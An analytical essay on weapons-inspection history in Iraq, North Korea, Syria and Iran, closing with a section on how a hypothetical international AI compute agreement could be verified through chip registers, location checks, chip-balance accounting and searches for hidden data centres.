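The Iraq Survey Group found no sign that Iraq restarted its most important weapons programmes in the almost four years after inspectors left in 1998. This suggests that the inspectors' presence was not the only thing restraining Iraq. Inspections may have had a lasting effect by destroying the factories and removing the nuclear material, but that is different from deterring Iraq through the fear of being caught.

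Sanctions are an obvious alternative explanation. They limited Iraq's income and its access to foreign equipment, and the poverty they helped cause made a new nuclear programme harder to afford. But they were in force throughout, so their existence alone cannot explain why missile work increased after 1998. The amount of money available may help explain it. In February 1998 the Council agreed to raise Iraq's permitted oil sales to just over $5.2 billion every six months, and larger oil exports also made smuggling and kickbacks easier to arrange. Iraq gained resources at about the time it lost its inspectors, so the missile record cannot fully separate the two effects.

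Import controls also had a mixed record. The embargo alone did not stop Iraq from smuggling in hundreds of engines. UNMOVIC found most of them within four months of returning. If inspectors had remained in Iraq, they would probably have found the engines sooner, and Iraq might not have risked buying so many.

Bombing destroyed a good deal in 1991, including much of the Muthanna chemical plant, the workshops that made biological warheads and the nuclear laboratory for separating plutonium. But pilots could hit only sites their governments knew about or happened to target. Al Hakam survived the war and expanded until 1995. Bombing and inspection were more effective together, because inspectors could find out what a building was for and confirm that its equipment was gone.

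Saddam Hussein's own decisions probably mattered most to Iraq's disarmament. Iraq destroyed most of its undeclared chemical and biological weapons in the summer of 1991, when inspections had barely begun. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that he put ending sanctions above all else, including keeping the weapons. But inspections affected that choice. Iraq said it destroyed the weapons secretly to avoid prolonging its dealings with UNSCOM, which suggests that it expected inspectors to find them and the Security Council to keep sanctions in place as a result.

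Sanctions and inspections therefore reinforced each other. Sanctions gave Iraq something to lose, and inspections made it more likely that a violation would end any chance of relief. For missiles, the evidence supports UNMOVIC's claim, with some qualifications. For nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, it supports a broader claim, that inspections, sanctions and war damage together led Iraq to give up programmes that it did not restart when one of those pressures disappeared.

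### Why disarmament did not produce confidence

In March 1999 a UN panel reviewing the work of UNSCOM and the IAEA concluded that "the bulk of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes has been eliminated". The panel also warned that important questions remained and that its assessment would become less reliable if inspectors stayed out of the country. Its conclusion was right, but governments still disagreed about Iraq's weapons four years later.

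Iraq had secretly destroyed much of the evidence that could have answered those questions. In 1995, UNSCOM had to withdraw some of its early favourable findings, which gave inspectors good reason to be slow to clear Iraq again.

American policy gave Iraq less reason to help the inspectors. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, said that the United States opposed lifting sanctions automatically once Iraq had disarmed. The Arms Control Association took her to mean that sanctions would stay until Saddam Hussein lost power, and argues that this effectively removed Iraq's only inducement to cooperate. Iraqi officials already suspected that inspectors would always ask for more. Their obstruction from 1997 onwards is poor evidence that Iraq still had weapons, since even a disarmed government might have refused to let foreigners search its security offices with nothing to gain from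 it.

Researchers have offered several explanations for why Iraq behaved as if it were guilty. Blix considered two when Pomper and Kerr asked him. Saddam Hussein might have wanted his enemies to think he still had weapons, or Iraqi officials might have been too proud to accept more intrusion than the resolutions required. The Iraq Survey Group thought Iraq was deliberately ambiguous about whether it had weapons, mainly with Iran in mind. Blix found it odd that anyone would keep up such a bluff until his country was occupied.

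*Saddam versus the Inspectors* (Koblentz, 2018) attributes much of the obstruction to the regime's fear for its own security. The same organisations hid weapons material and guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspectors who investigated the concealment could also expose how he was protected from coups and assassination. This explains why Iraq resisted searches of palaces and security offices even after it had nothing important left to hide there. The American eavesdropping shows that the fear was reasonable.

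Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, draws on Iraqi records and interviews to challenge the idea that Iraq had a consistent strategy of ambiguity. She argues that a government that has cheated has to decide how much of its past to reveal. Full disclosure might show that it has changed, but it also proves that it lied, and may bring punishment or further suspicion. Iraq's leaders disagreed about what to reveal, and they had trouble getting frightened subordinates to carry out their decisions. The scientists who concealed where they had dumped anthrax fit her account well. They kept the location from their own president as well as the UN, and their silence left one of the most serious questions about Iraq's weapons unresolved.

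These explanations may apply to different years and different officials. Deliberate bluffing seems the least convincing explanation for early 2003, when Iraq was digging up old bombs and destroying usable missiles in the hope of avoiding an invasion. Kelley says that Iraq had completely reversed course by then, and that the IAEA had thoroughly documented that it had no nuclear programme. The invasion went ahead anyway, and one lesson he draws is that other governments may refuse to accept even successful disarmament.

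Sceptics think the absence of weapons in 2003 has made the inspections look better than they were. The Conversation argues that the inspectors showed that disarmament "can be verified to a high degree of confidence", and that the Iraq Survey Group validated their findings. This is fair for nuclear weapons, but UNMOVIC had not concluded that Iraq was free of chemical and biological weapons. Blix told the Council in June 2003 that the long list of missing items was no shorter, and that without better evidence from Iraq the international community could not be confident that its past programmes had ended. Most of that confidence came only after more than a year of searching under military occupation.

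Sceptics can also cite UNMOVIC's own reviewers, who doubt that even limited success would have been assured without military, political and economic pressure from the Security Council's permanent members. Duelfer had argued in September 2002 that inspections in Iraq were bound to fail, partly because that pressure would not last. Two years later, as head of the Iraq Survey Group, he reported that Iraq had no stocks of banned weapons. He had underestimated how much the earlier inspections had helped to disarm Iraq, but he was right that inspectors would struggle to prove that it had no such stocks while Saddam Hussein was still in power.

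## Enforcement when a state refuses inspection

Inspectors who are refused access to a site can document the refusal, wait and write a report. Only governments can impose a penalty, usually through the UN Security Council, and doing so takes several separate decisions.

### From a blocked inspection to a penalty

| Step | Who decides | How it can stall |
|---|---|---|
| Technical report | The head of the inspectorate | The refusal seems too minor to report, or the head softens the report to keep political support |
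| Finding of non-compliance | The inspectorate's governing body, which for nuclear safeguards is the IAEA's 35-member board | Members want to give the state more time |
| Referral to the Security Council | The same governing body | Members make the finding but postpone the referral |
| Demand | The Council, by nine of 15 votes with no veto | A permanent member vetoes it, or abstentions show that nobody will enforce it |
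| Sanctions or force | The Council, or governments acting without it | A veto, or reluctance to bear the cost |

UNSCOM reported directly to the Council, so it did not need a governing body to make a finding or a referral. It still faced pressure over its reports. Duelfer recounts that in spring 1995 some Council members were asking how much work remained, and France proposed monthly progress reports. Ekeus saw his support weakening, and his June report skipped over some of his experts' doubts about chemical weapons and missiles. Iraq was satisfied and made a partial admission about its biological weapons program, but Hussein Kamel's defection soon showed that the experts had been right.

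### The breakdown in Iraq, 1997–1998

In June 1997 Iraqi officials grabbed at the controls of UNSCOM helicopters in flight and blocked access to several sites. According to the Arms Control Association, the Security Council condemned this in Resolution 1115 and suspended its regular 60-day reviews of sanctions. In October, after Iraq had barred inspectors from presidential sites, Resolution 1134 again demanded cooperation, but five members abstained, including China, France and Russia. Within days Iraq ordered the American inspectors out. UNSCOM and the IAEA withdrew most of the remaining inspectors, and the United States sent forces to the region without the Council's backing. Russia negotiated the inspectors' return on 20 November.

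Duelfer emphasises the commercial reasons for the split. Russia had an agreement to develop a large Iraqi oil field once sanctions ended, and Iraq steered its oil-for-food contracts towards governments that supported it. The Council was also receiving UN reports on the harm that sanctions were doing to children, alongside inspectors' reports that Iraq had not yet complied. Members asked whether the remaining questions justified that harm. This was reasonable to ask, given how little Iraq turned out to have left, even if Iraq's supporters also hoped to win contracts.

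After Kofi Annan's February 1998 agreement, inspectors visited the presidential sites without incident. The dispute then shifted to when inspections would end. In late July the IAEA said it could not close Iraq's nuclear file, and the Council rejected a Russian proposal to stop the nuclear investigation. A few days later Richard Butler, UNSCOM's chairman, told a senior Iraqi official that UNSCOM's inspections also had to continue. On 5 August Iraq suspended cooperation with inspections but still allowed monitoring.

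The Council responded by offering Iraq the comprehensive review of its disarmament that Iraq had long demanded, on condition that it readmit the inspectors. But the plan the Council approved on 30 October did not promise to lift the oil embargo if the review went well. The next day Iraq stopped the monitoring too.

On 14 November, with American and British forces about to attack, Iraq promised to cooperate. A month later Butler reported that it had not fully cooperated. The inspectors left on 16 December, and within hours the United States and Britain began Operation Desert Fox, four days of air strikes. The attack surprised other Council members, some of whom condemned it. Iraq declared that inspections were over.

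Duelfer counts only one other attack in support of the inspectors. In January 1993 American, British and French aircraft bombed Iraq after it refused to let UNSCOM's aircraft fly in, and Iraq lifted the ban. This was a single refusal that Iraq could easily reverse, and the Council had already warned of serious consequences. In 1998 the complaint was about Iraq's cooperation in general, and the Council had not agreed on what Iraq could do to settle it.

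### Sanctions relief as an incentive

Under Resolution 687, the Security Council was to lift sanctions once it agreed that Iraq had disarmed. The United States could therefore keep sanctions in place with its veto, and Iraq had good reason to expect this after Madeleine Albright's 1997 statement. UNMOVIC records that Iraqi officials often described inspection as a means of prolonging sanctions indefinitely. The inspectors would not accept another declaration without evidence, and Iraq saw little point in supplying evidence if sanctions would remain.

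Suppose full disclosure would do a government 10 units of harm, by exposing old lies and security secrets, and ending sanctions would bring it 50 units of benefit. Disclosure is worthwhile if the government thinks it has more than a 20% chance of bringing relief (10/50). If it puts the chance at 5%, it will keep quiet. Harsher sanctions that raised the benefit of relief to 100 units would lower the threshold only to 10%, so it still wouldn't disclose. In a case like this, making the promise of relief more believable would encourage disclosure more than harsher sanctions would.

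In 2002 Duelfer thought that the incentive of sanctions relief had failed because Iraq valued its weapons more than its oil exports. The Iraq Survey Group later found that ending sanctions was Saddam Hussein's top priority, which suggests that the reward was large enough but Iraq doubted it would receive it.

The Council also granted some relief without linking it to inspection, as in February 1998, when it raised the limit on Iraq's oil sales mainly to pay for humanitarian goods. This was a good reason, but it left the Council with less to offer Iraq in return for disarming. The Council could have tied smaller rewards to particular steps, such as resolving the missile questions. UNSCOM had to withdraw favourable conclusions in 1995, which suggests that such a scheme would also need a quick way to reimpose sanctions.

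### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. It then declared that it had separated plutonium from spent reactor fuel once, in 1990, obtaining about 90 grams. IAEA inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and wiped surfaces inside the reprocessing plant at Yongbyon.

Chemists can estimate when somebody separated plutonium. One of its isotopes, plutonium-241, has a half-life of about 14 years and decays into americium-241, which reprocessing removes. If the plutonium contains no americium at the start, the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 after t years is about:

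e^(0.0485t) − 1

Separation removes americium-241 from plutonium, and more then builds up as plutonium-241 decays. The ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 therefore shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. It is about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. Plutonium from a single separation should all be the same age. The samples from Yongbyon showed different ages, which implied that North Korea had separated plutonium at least three times between 1989 and 1991. The isotopes in the waste also did not match those in the declared plutonium, so some of the separated plutonium was probably missing.

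The analysis showed that the declaration was false, but not whether North Korea had hidden grams or kilograms of plutonium. Inspectors needed to sample more of the waste to find out. American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites at Yongbyon that seemed to store it, and signs that North Korea had tried to disguise them. North Korea called them military sites and refused access, so Blix requested a special inspection in February 1993. The board examined the photographs and gave North Korea a month to comply.

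On 12 March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April and referred the case to the Security Council. On 11 May the Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty. China, which could have vetoed sanctions, abstained. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect, but it never opened the two sites. Only about three months passed between the announcement and the suspension, so delay does not explain the failure to gain access.

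Inspectors lost another source of evidence in spring 1994, when North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor without letting the inspectors set aside a selection for measurement. Fuel that had been in the reactor since 1986 would be more heavily irradiated than fuel loaded in 1989, so the measurements could have shown whether North Korea had secretly removed an earlier load. The IAEA concluded that it could no longer reconstruct the reactor's history.

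The United States prepared to seek sanctions and considered bombing Yongbyon. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June 1994 and opened the way to a deal. Under the Agreed Framework, signed that October, North Korea froze its plutonium plants under IAEA monitoring in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. It did not have to account fully for its past plutonium until much of the reactor project was complete, and the project never got that far. The deal collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

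The deal rewarded a refusal, as critics objected, but it also stopped known plutonium production for eight years, which a special inspection could not have done. The drawback was that inspectors still did not know how much plutonium North Korea already had.

### Syria's chemical weapons

A nerve agent attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in August 2013, and the United States prepared to bomb Syria. Russia and the United States then agreed that Syria would join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up its chemical weapons. The Security Council endorsed the plan in Resolution 2118 and threatened measures under Chapter VII if Syria violated it.

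Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and precursors. The OPCW verified these stocks and oversaw the destruction of production equipment within weeks. The last declared chemicals left the country in June 2014, during a civil war, and their destruction finished in January 2016.

Syria's declaration was incomplete. The OPCW formed a special team to question Syria about it, and Syria later declared more sites, including a plant for making ricin, a poison from castor beans. Inspectors also found traces of nerve agents at a research site where Syria had declared no such work. In April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible, partly because impurities in the sarin matched a precursor from Syria's stockpile.

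Russia blocked the UN Security Council's response. Russia and China had already vetoed sanctions on Syria over earlier chemical attacks, and in late 2017 Russia vetoed renewal of the investigators' mandate. The United States struck a Syrian airbase in 2017 and, with Britain and France, struck Syria again in 2018, both times without the Council's authorisation. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights, about the strongest penalty they could impose on their own.

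Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The new authorities invited the OPCW in, and its teams began work in March 2025. The organisation said that more than 100 additional sites might have been connected with the weapons programme, several times the number Assad's government had declared. During 2025 its teams visited some of them, took samples, collected documents and interviewed people who had worked in the programme. Some of the sites may prove irrelevant, and looting and Israeli air strikes have damaged evidence. But inspectors could now interview witnesses without Assad's officials controlling the conversation, a freedom UNSCOM rarely had with witnesses in Iraq.

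### Iran under the 2015 agreement

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Inspectors could visit its enrichment plants daily and monitor its uranium mines and the workshops that made centrifuge parts. Iran also provisionally applied the Additional Protocol. A dispute over access to a suspected undeclared site could last at most 24 days. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to settle it, a commission of the parties had seven more to decide by majority vote, and Iran then had three to comply.

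The agreement also prevented Iran's friends on the Security Council from vetoing the return of UN sanctions. If one of the other parties complained of a serious violation, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue the relief, and any permanent member could veto that continuation.

This mechanism protected the other parties if Iran cheated, but nothing comparable protected Iran if one of them stopped providing sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although the IAEA had been reporting that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that in February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and inspectors lost access to the centrifuge workshops. They could still measure the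 uranium at declared plants. By June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had 9,875 kilograms of enriched uranium, almost 49 times the agreement's limit, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60% (bomb material is usually enriched to about 90%).

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance because Iran had failed to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

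Access partly recovered that autumn. Iran and the IAEA agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo on 9 September, and by November the agency had inspected many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA 2025). Meanwhile, Britain, France and Germany had used the 2015 mechanism to restore UN sanctions, which Russia and China could not block. On 20 November the IAEA's board demanded fuller information about Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated. The sanctions mechanism had worked as designed, but it did not bring inspectors back to the bombed sites.

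The IAEA board still had not referred its June 2025 finding to the Security Council. In the UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), four Western governments describe the referral as mandatory and say the board had put it off at meeting after meeting. They claim that this patience had not improved Iran's cooperation. That is mostly fair, but it leaves out the inspections of autumn 2025. A new American and Israeli attack on 28 February 2026 halted the agency's work again.

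The board finally voted for referral on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) contrasts this with the 2006 referral, after which the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and then imposed several rounds of sanctions. This time Russia and China voted against the referral. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility" (Khaleej Times, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). On 27 October Russia and China also voted against the Council's agenda for a briefing on Iran (Anews, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access*, 2026). The briefing went ahead because vetoes do not apply to procedural votes, but either country could veto new sanctions.

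### Access in Iran as of November 2026

Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities, and one other location where it uses nuclear material.

| Declared facilities | Number | Inspectors' access |
|---|---|---|
| Held nuclear material and affected by the June 2025 attacks | 7 | None since the attacks |
| Khondab research reactor, damaged while under construction | 1 | None since May 2025 |
| Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant, declared just before the attacks | 1 | None ever |
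| Three reactor units at Bushehr, one of them operating | 3 | Visits in June and autumn 2026 |
| Other facilities unaffected by the June 2025 attacks | 10 | Many visited in 2025; none open to inspectors in late 2026 |

The IAEA does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is. Iran had agreed to a visit in June 2025, but the attacks prevented it. In June 2026, Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that inspections would resume after a preliminary agreement between Iran and the United States to end the war. Inspectors have since returned only to Bushehr.

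The IAEA has also lost continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record of seals, camera images and measurements it uses to track nuclear material. It cannot say how much enriched uranium survived or where it is. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* notes that, by the IAEA's yardstick, the 60% material would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, and that the agency thinks more than 200 kilograms remains at one site. By that yardstick, one bomb needs about 44 kilograms, so even if Iran readmitted inspectors and they accounted for 90% of the stock, the rest could still be enough for a weapon. Some of that remainder may be in damaged containers or under rubble.

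Satellite images cannot replace these measurements. In February 2026 they showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but not what the vehicles carried. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council in October that remote monitoring had found no sign that Iran was repairing or rebuilding the bombed facilities. He added that "nothing replaces access", according to Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*.

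Iran blames the attacks, and its ambassador to the IAEA said in September that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* reports that the four Western governments responded in November by citing Grossi's view that no technical reason now prevents access. In Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي*, Grossi says that Iran now also wants a wider political agreement before inspectors return. An Iranian deputy foreign minister suggested that the real purpose of inspecting the damaged sites was probably to assess how well American weapons had worked.

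That suspicion has some basis, because a detailed account of the damage would help anyone planning another attack, and the United States sits on the IAEA's board. But the suspicion does not justify hiding the uranium. If Iran moved the surviving containers to an undamaged building, inspectors could weigh and sample them without learning much about the damage.

### Failures of detection and failures to act

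Inspectors gave governments early warning that North Korea's declaration was false and that Syria's and Iran's were incomplete. They often could not establish how much was missing because the state refused the access they needed to find out. This uncertainty made it easier for governments to disagree about enforcement. In 1993, for example, a government that opposed sanctions on North Korea could point out that inspectors had not shown the country had enough hidden plutonium for a bomb.

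Iraq in 1998 was different, because most of the weapons that inspectors were looking for no longer existed. Inspectors correctly reported that Iraq was obstructing them, and a united Council might have gained them access to more offices. But the Council would still have had to decide how much unexplained material it could accept and still lift sanctions, and its members never agreed on that.

UNMOVIC's reviewers say effective inspection requires cohesion among the Council's permanent members. The Syrian case supports this view. Syria gave up its declared stockpile while Russia and the United States were cooperating, and the Council did not penalize it after they fell out. Cohesion was not enough with Iran after 2006. Iran kept enriching uranium through years of UN sanctions, and accepted strict limits only when the governments negotiating with it offered sanctions relief and let it continue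 some enrichment.

Threats of force have generally secured more access than the use of force. Iraq yielded to threats in November 1998 and again in 2002, and Syria did in 2013. A state under threat can avoid an attack by admitting inspectors, but after an attack it has less to gain from admitting them, and the inspectors have usually left for their own safety. Inspectors stayed out of Iraq for almost four years after Desert Fox, and they have not returned to Iran's bombed sites since June 2025. The brief strikes on Iraq in January 1993 are the main exception. A threat works only if the state believes that cooperation will prevent an attack. That became harder to believe after the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 while inspectors were still asking for more time.

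## Counting AI chips and finding undeclared data centres

Suppose the United States, China and other governments agreed that anyone training an AI model with more than 10^25 FLOP must declare the training run and let inspectors monitor it. No such agreement exists, but the threshold is realistic. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, notes that the EU's AI Act already requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models above it, and that a Californian law regulates developers above 10^26. Under this agreement, OpenAI would have had to declare its training runs for GPT-4 and GPT-5, which used 2.1 × 10^25 and 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP respectively, according to estimates Rahman cites from the research group Epoch AI.

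Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that would ban AI training above a set amount of compute. The proposed limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

### Declared runs, known data centres and hidden chips

Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' work according to the ways a government or company could cheat. A developer might make a false declaration about a training run, or truthfully declare one that breaks the rules. An operator might use part of a known data centre for an undeclared run. A government might keep a large stock of chips in a building unknown to inspectors. A cheat will presumably choose the method inspectors are least likely to detect, so a regime is only about as effective as its weakest check.

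Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. If fully developed, each could cover all these kinds of cheating by itself.

| Layer | How it works | Use against hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of what they ran | Chips stop working without regular approval |
| Network taps | Devices copy samples of the data passing between chips | Sealed servers stop working without approval |
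| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and other physical signs of activity | Inspectors follow random samples of chips from factory to destruction |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations to inspectors | Staff reveal a hidden site |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Inconsistent answers point to a hidden site |
| National intelligence | Governments use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Agencies can search without the host's cooperation |

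The technical layers are not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade them until researchers solve a long list of problems, and note that individuals on small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chooses its staff for loyalty.

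Satellite images and inspections of suspected sites are only supplements in this scheme, because Baker and colleagues think a state could evade them. Both were much more important in Iraq, but relying on them less seems right for AI chips. Satellites could help track Iraq's huge calutron magnets, whereas a truckload of AI chips looks like any other delivery of computers.

### How a chip register would work

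A chip register lists every AI chip with its serial number, owner and location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that data centre operators register their chips with a central regulator and update the entry whenever they sell one. A full register would follow each chip through its life:

1. Chipmakers report the serial number of every finished chip. Inspectors compare the total with deliveries of parts. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips use, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, so a chipmaker could not easily hide extra production from its suppliers.
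2. Exporters and customs officers record each shipment. Inspectors match the export licence and invoice against the carrier's tracking data and the buyer's warehouse receipts.
3. The data centre operator registers the chips on arrival. Inspectors count them, check a random sample of serial numbers, and fit seals or cameras that would show if anyone removed a server.
4. Both seller and buyer report any later transfer, as suppliers and Iraq had to do for dual-use goods.
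5. Inspectors watch the destruction of worn-out chips. Otherwise an owner could report chips as scrapped and move them to a hidden site.

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain that American export filings show how many chips a customer has received over time, but not how many it holds today. Only a special category of approved foreign data centres has to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Many chips pass through server builders, a few large distributors and scattered small resellers. Documents can be forged at any of these stages, so Avellar and Grunewald rate paperwork checks as weak and on-site inspection as strong.

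Inspectors can test a register with a fairly small sample. If 1% of the registered chips were missing, checking 300 serial numbers at random would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them missing (1 − 0.99^300). But this would not reveal chips that nobody had registered.

A serial number on a label is also easy to fake. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, a server manufacturer, with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald recount the allegation that, before inspectors arrived, the conspirators shipped the real servers and set out non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm.

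Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to check their hosts' identities against names supplied in advance, examine stickers for tampering and test whether the machines work. They also suggest requiring owners to send back particular chips at short notice, because an owner who had sold them could not do so. Remote video tours would cost less than visits, but a host could stage them or generate false footage with AI.

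### Physical counts and chips that report their location

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* compares physically counting chips with using chips that can prove their approximate location. The report comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is not neutral about the need for an agreement. In its *Summary* of the report, MIRI warns that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone.

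The usual way to check a chip's location uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret digital key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the answer arrives within four milliseconds, or two each way, the chip must be within 600 kilometres. Its owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem further away but cannot make it seem nearer. Using several servers narrows the area where the chip could be. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an estimate that this would take several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

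| | Physical counts | Location-reporting chips |
|---|---|---|
| When available | Now | At least two years if new secure chips are necessary; an add-on device might take two to three |
| Access to data centres | Repeated visits, probably with cameras | None once the equipment is in place, except to check for tampering |
| What they establish | Which chips are in a particular building | A chip's approximate location |
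| Main way to cheat | Move chips between visits or display replicas | Extract the key and answer from another computer |
| Existing chips | Inspectors can count any they can find | Many would need extra hardware, so inspectors would first have to find them |

NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, already contains such a key, but according to MIRI's report, the chip probably could not resist a capable government with physical access to it. The add-on device would sit beside the chip in an enclosure that destroys the chip if the enclosure is tampered with. Each government would have to trust that the other had not built in a secret way to extract the key.

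Export controls mainly concern whether a chip has crossed a border, so an approximate location is often enough. *5G CATS* (2026) calls timed exchanges the state of the art and describes a proposed American law, the Chip Security Act, that would require location checks. An agreement between governments needs more precision. If China moved chips to a secret building 50 kilometres from their declared site, the chips would still be in China, and the reply time might change by only about half a millisecond, which ordinary network delays could hide.

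Inspectors checking a government's own data centres would therefore rely mainly on physical counts. Location checks could still help them choose where to inspect next, because a chip that stopped responding would need an explanation. Avellar and Grunewald recommend this combination, but note that timed exchanges reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

### How many missing chips are too many

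A chip balance works like the material balances that UNSCOM drew up in Iraq. Inspectors take a country's opening stock of chips, add those it made or imported, subtract those it exported or scrapped, and compare the result with what they can find.

Suppose a country has 2 million registered chips and inspectors cannot trace 1% of them, which leaves 20,000 missing. Assume that each can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the missing chips could perform:

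20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is about three times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and close to its estimate for GPT-5. An inventory that was 99% complete could still miss enough chips for a training run six times over the limit.

The table starts from each threshold and gives the number of missing chips that would be enough to reach it. The percentages are shares of the 2 million registered chips.

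| Threshold (FLOP) | Chips needed in 90 days | Chips needed in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 320 (0.016%) | 40 (0.002%) |
| 10^25 | 3,200 (0.16%) | 400 (0.02%) |
| 10^26 | 32,000 (1.6%) | 4,000 (0.2%) |
| 10^27 | 320,000 (16%) | 40,000 (2%) |

Inspectors would have to trace at least 99.84% of the chips to rule out a 90-day run at the 10^25 FLOP threshold. UNSCOM fell just short of that rate even with Iraq's imported Scuds, accounting for 817 of 819, or 99.76%. The same accuracy would leave about 4,900 of the 2 million chips missing, enough for 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days.

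Scrapping could easily produce larger errors than that. If owners scrapped 3% of their chips each year (an invented figure), 60,000 would leave the register. A government could divert 3,200 of them by overstating the number scrapped by about 5%, unless inspectors had watched the destruction or examined the remains.

The acceptable error would also shrink over time. MIRI's report cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10^24 in two years. The number of missing chips that could produce it in 90 days would fall from 3,200 to about 360. Faster chips would reduce the number further.

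But missing chips do not prove that anyone has a secret data centre, because owners lose track of equipment and clerks mistype serial numbers. A thousand companies that had each mislaid 20 chips would be much less worrying than one state laboratory that could not find 20,000. Inspectors should therefore look at who is missing chips as well as how many are missing. Governments would still have to decide how many missing chips to tolerate, as they did when they argued over the number of test-ban inspections.

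No government could draw up such a balance for the whole world today. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million untraced. Under the assumptions above, a million chips could perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, more than even the loosest of the four proposed bans would allow. Many of these chips may belong to ordinary businesses that nobody has asked to declare them, but inspectors could not assume that.

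### Looking for hidden data centres

The War on the Rocks article on AI verification describes compute monitoring as "moderately transparent" because data centres and their power sources are visible. This is true of the largest sites. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would draw about 150 megawatts, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026). Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to catalogue large sites that together house about 3 million frontier AI chips, or about 15% of the world's total.

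Smaller sites are much harder to tell apart from other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that the main clue is the cooling equipment. Their figures for sites of different sizes, measured in H100 equivalents, are as follows.

| Chips | Approximate power | Visible cooling equipment | Similar sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building of about 2,000 square metres | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide |
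| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 data centres |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the chips fit in a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres and millions of other businesses |

The evidence that satellites can find sites above 10 MW comes from a single open study. Its software recognised every data centre above that size in the sample and missed all four below it, though intelligence agencies may do better. The study did not test whether the software could find disguised sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

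Electricity records could help inspectors find undeclared data centres because data centres use power steadily day and night. But smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines, some of which draw up to 500 MW in the United States, also use power this way. Inspectors would also need the electricity company's records, which a government hiding a data centre could withhold or falsify.

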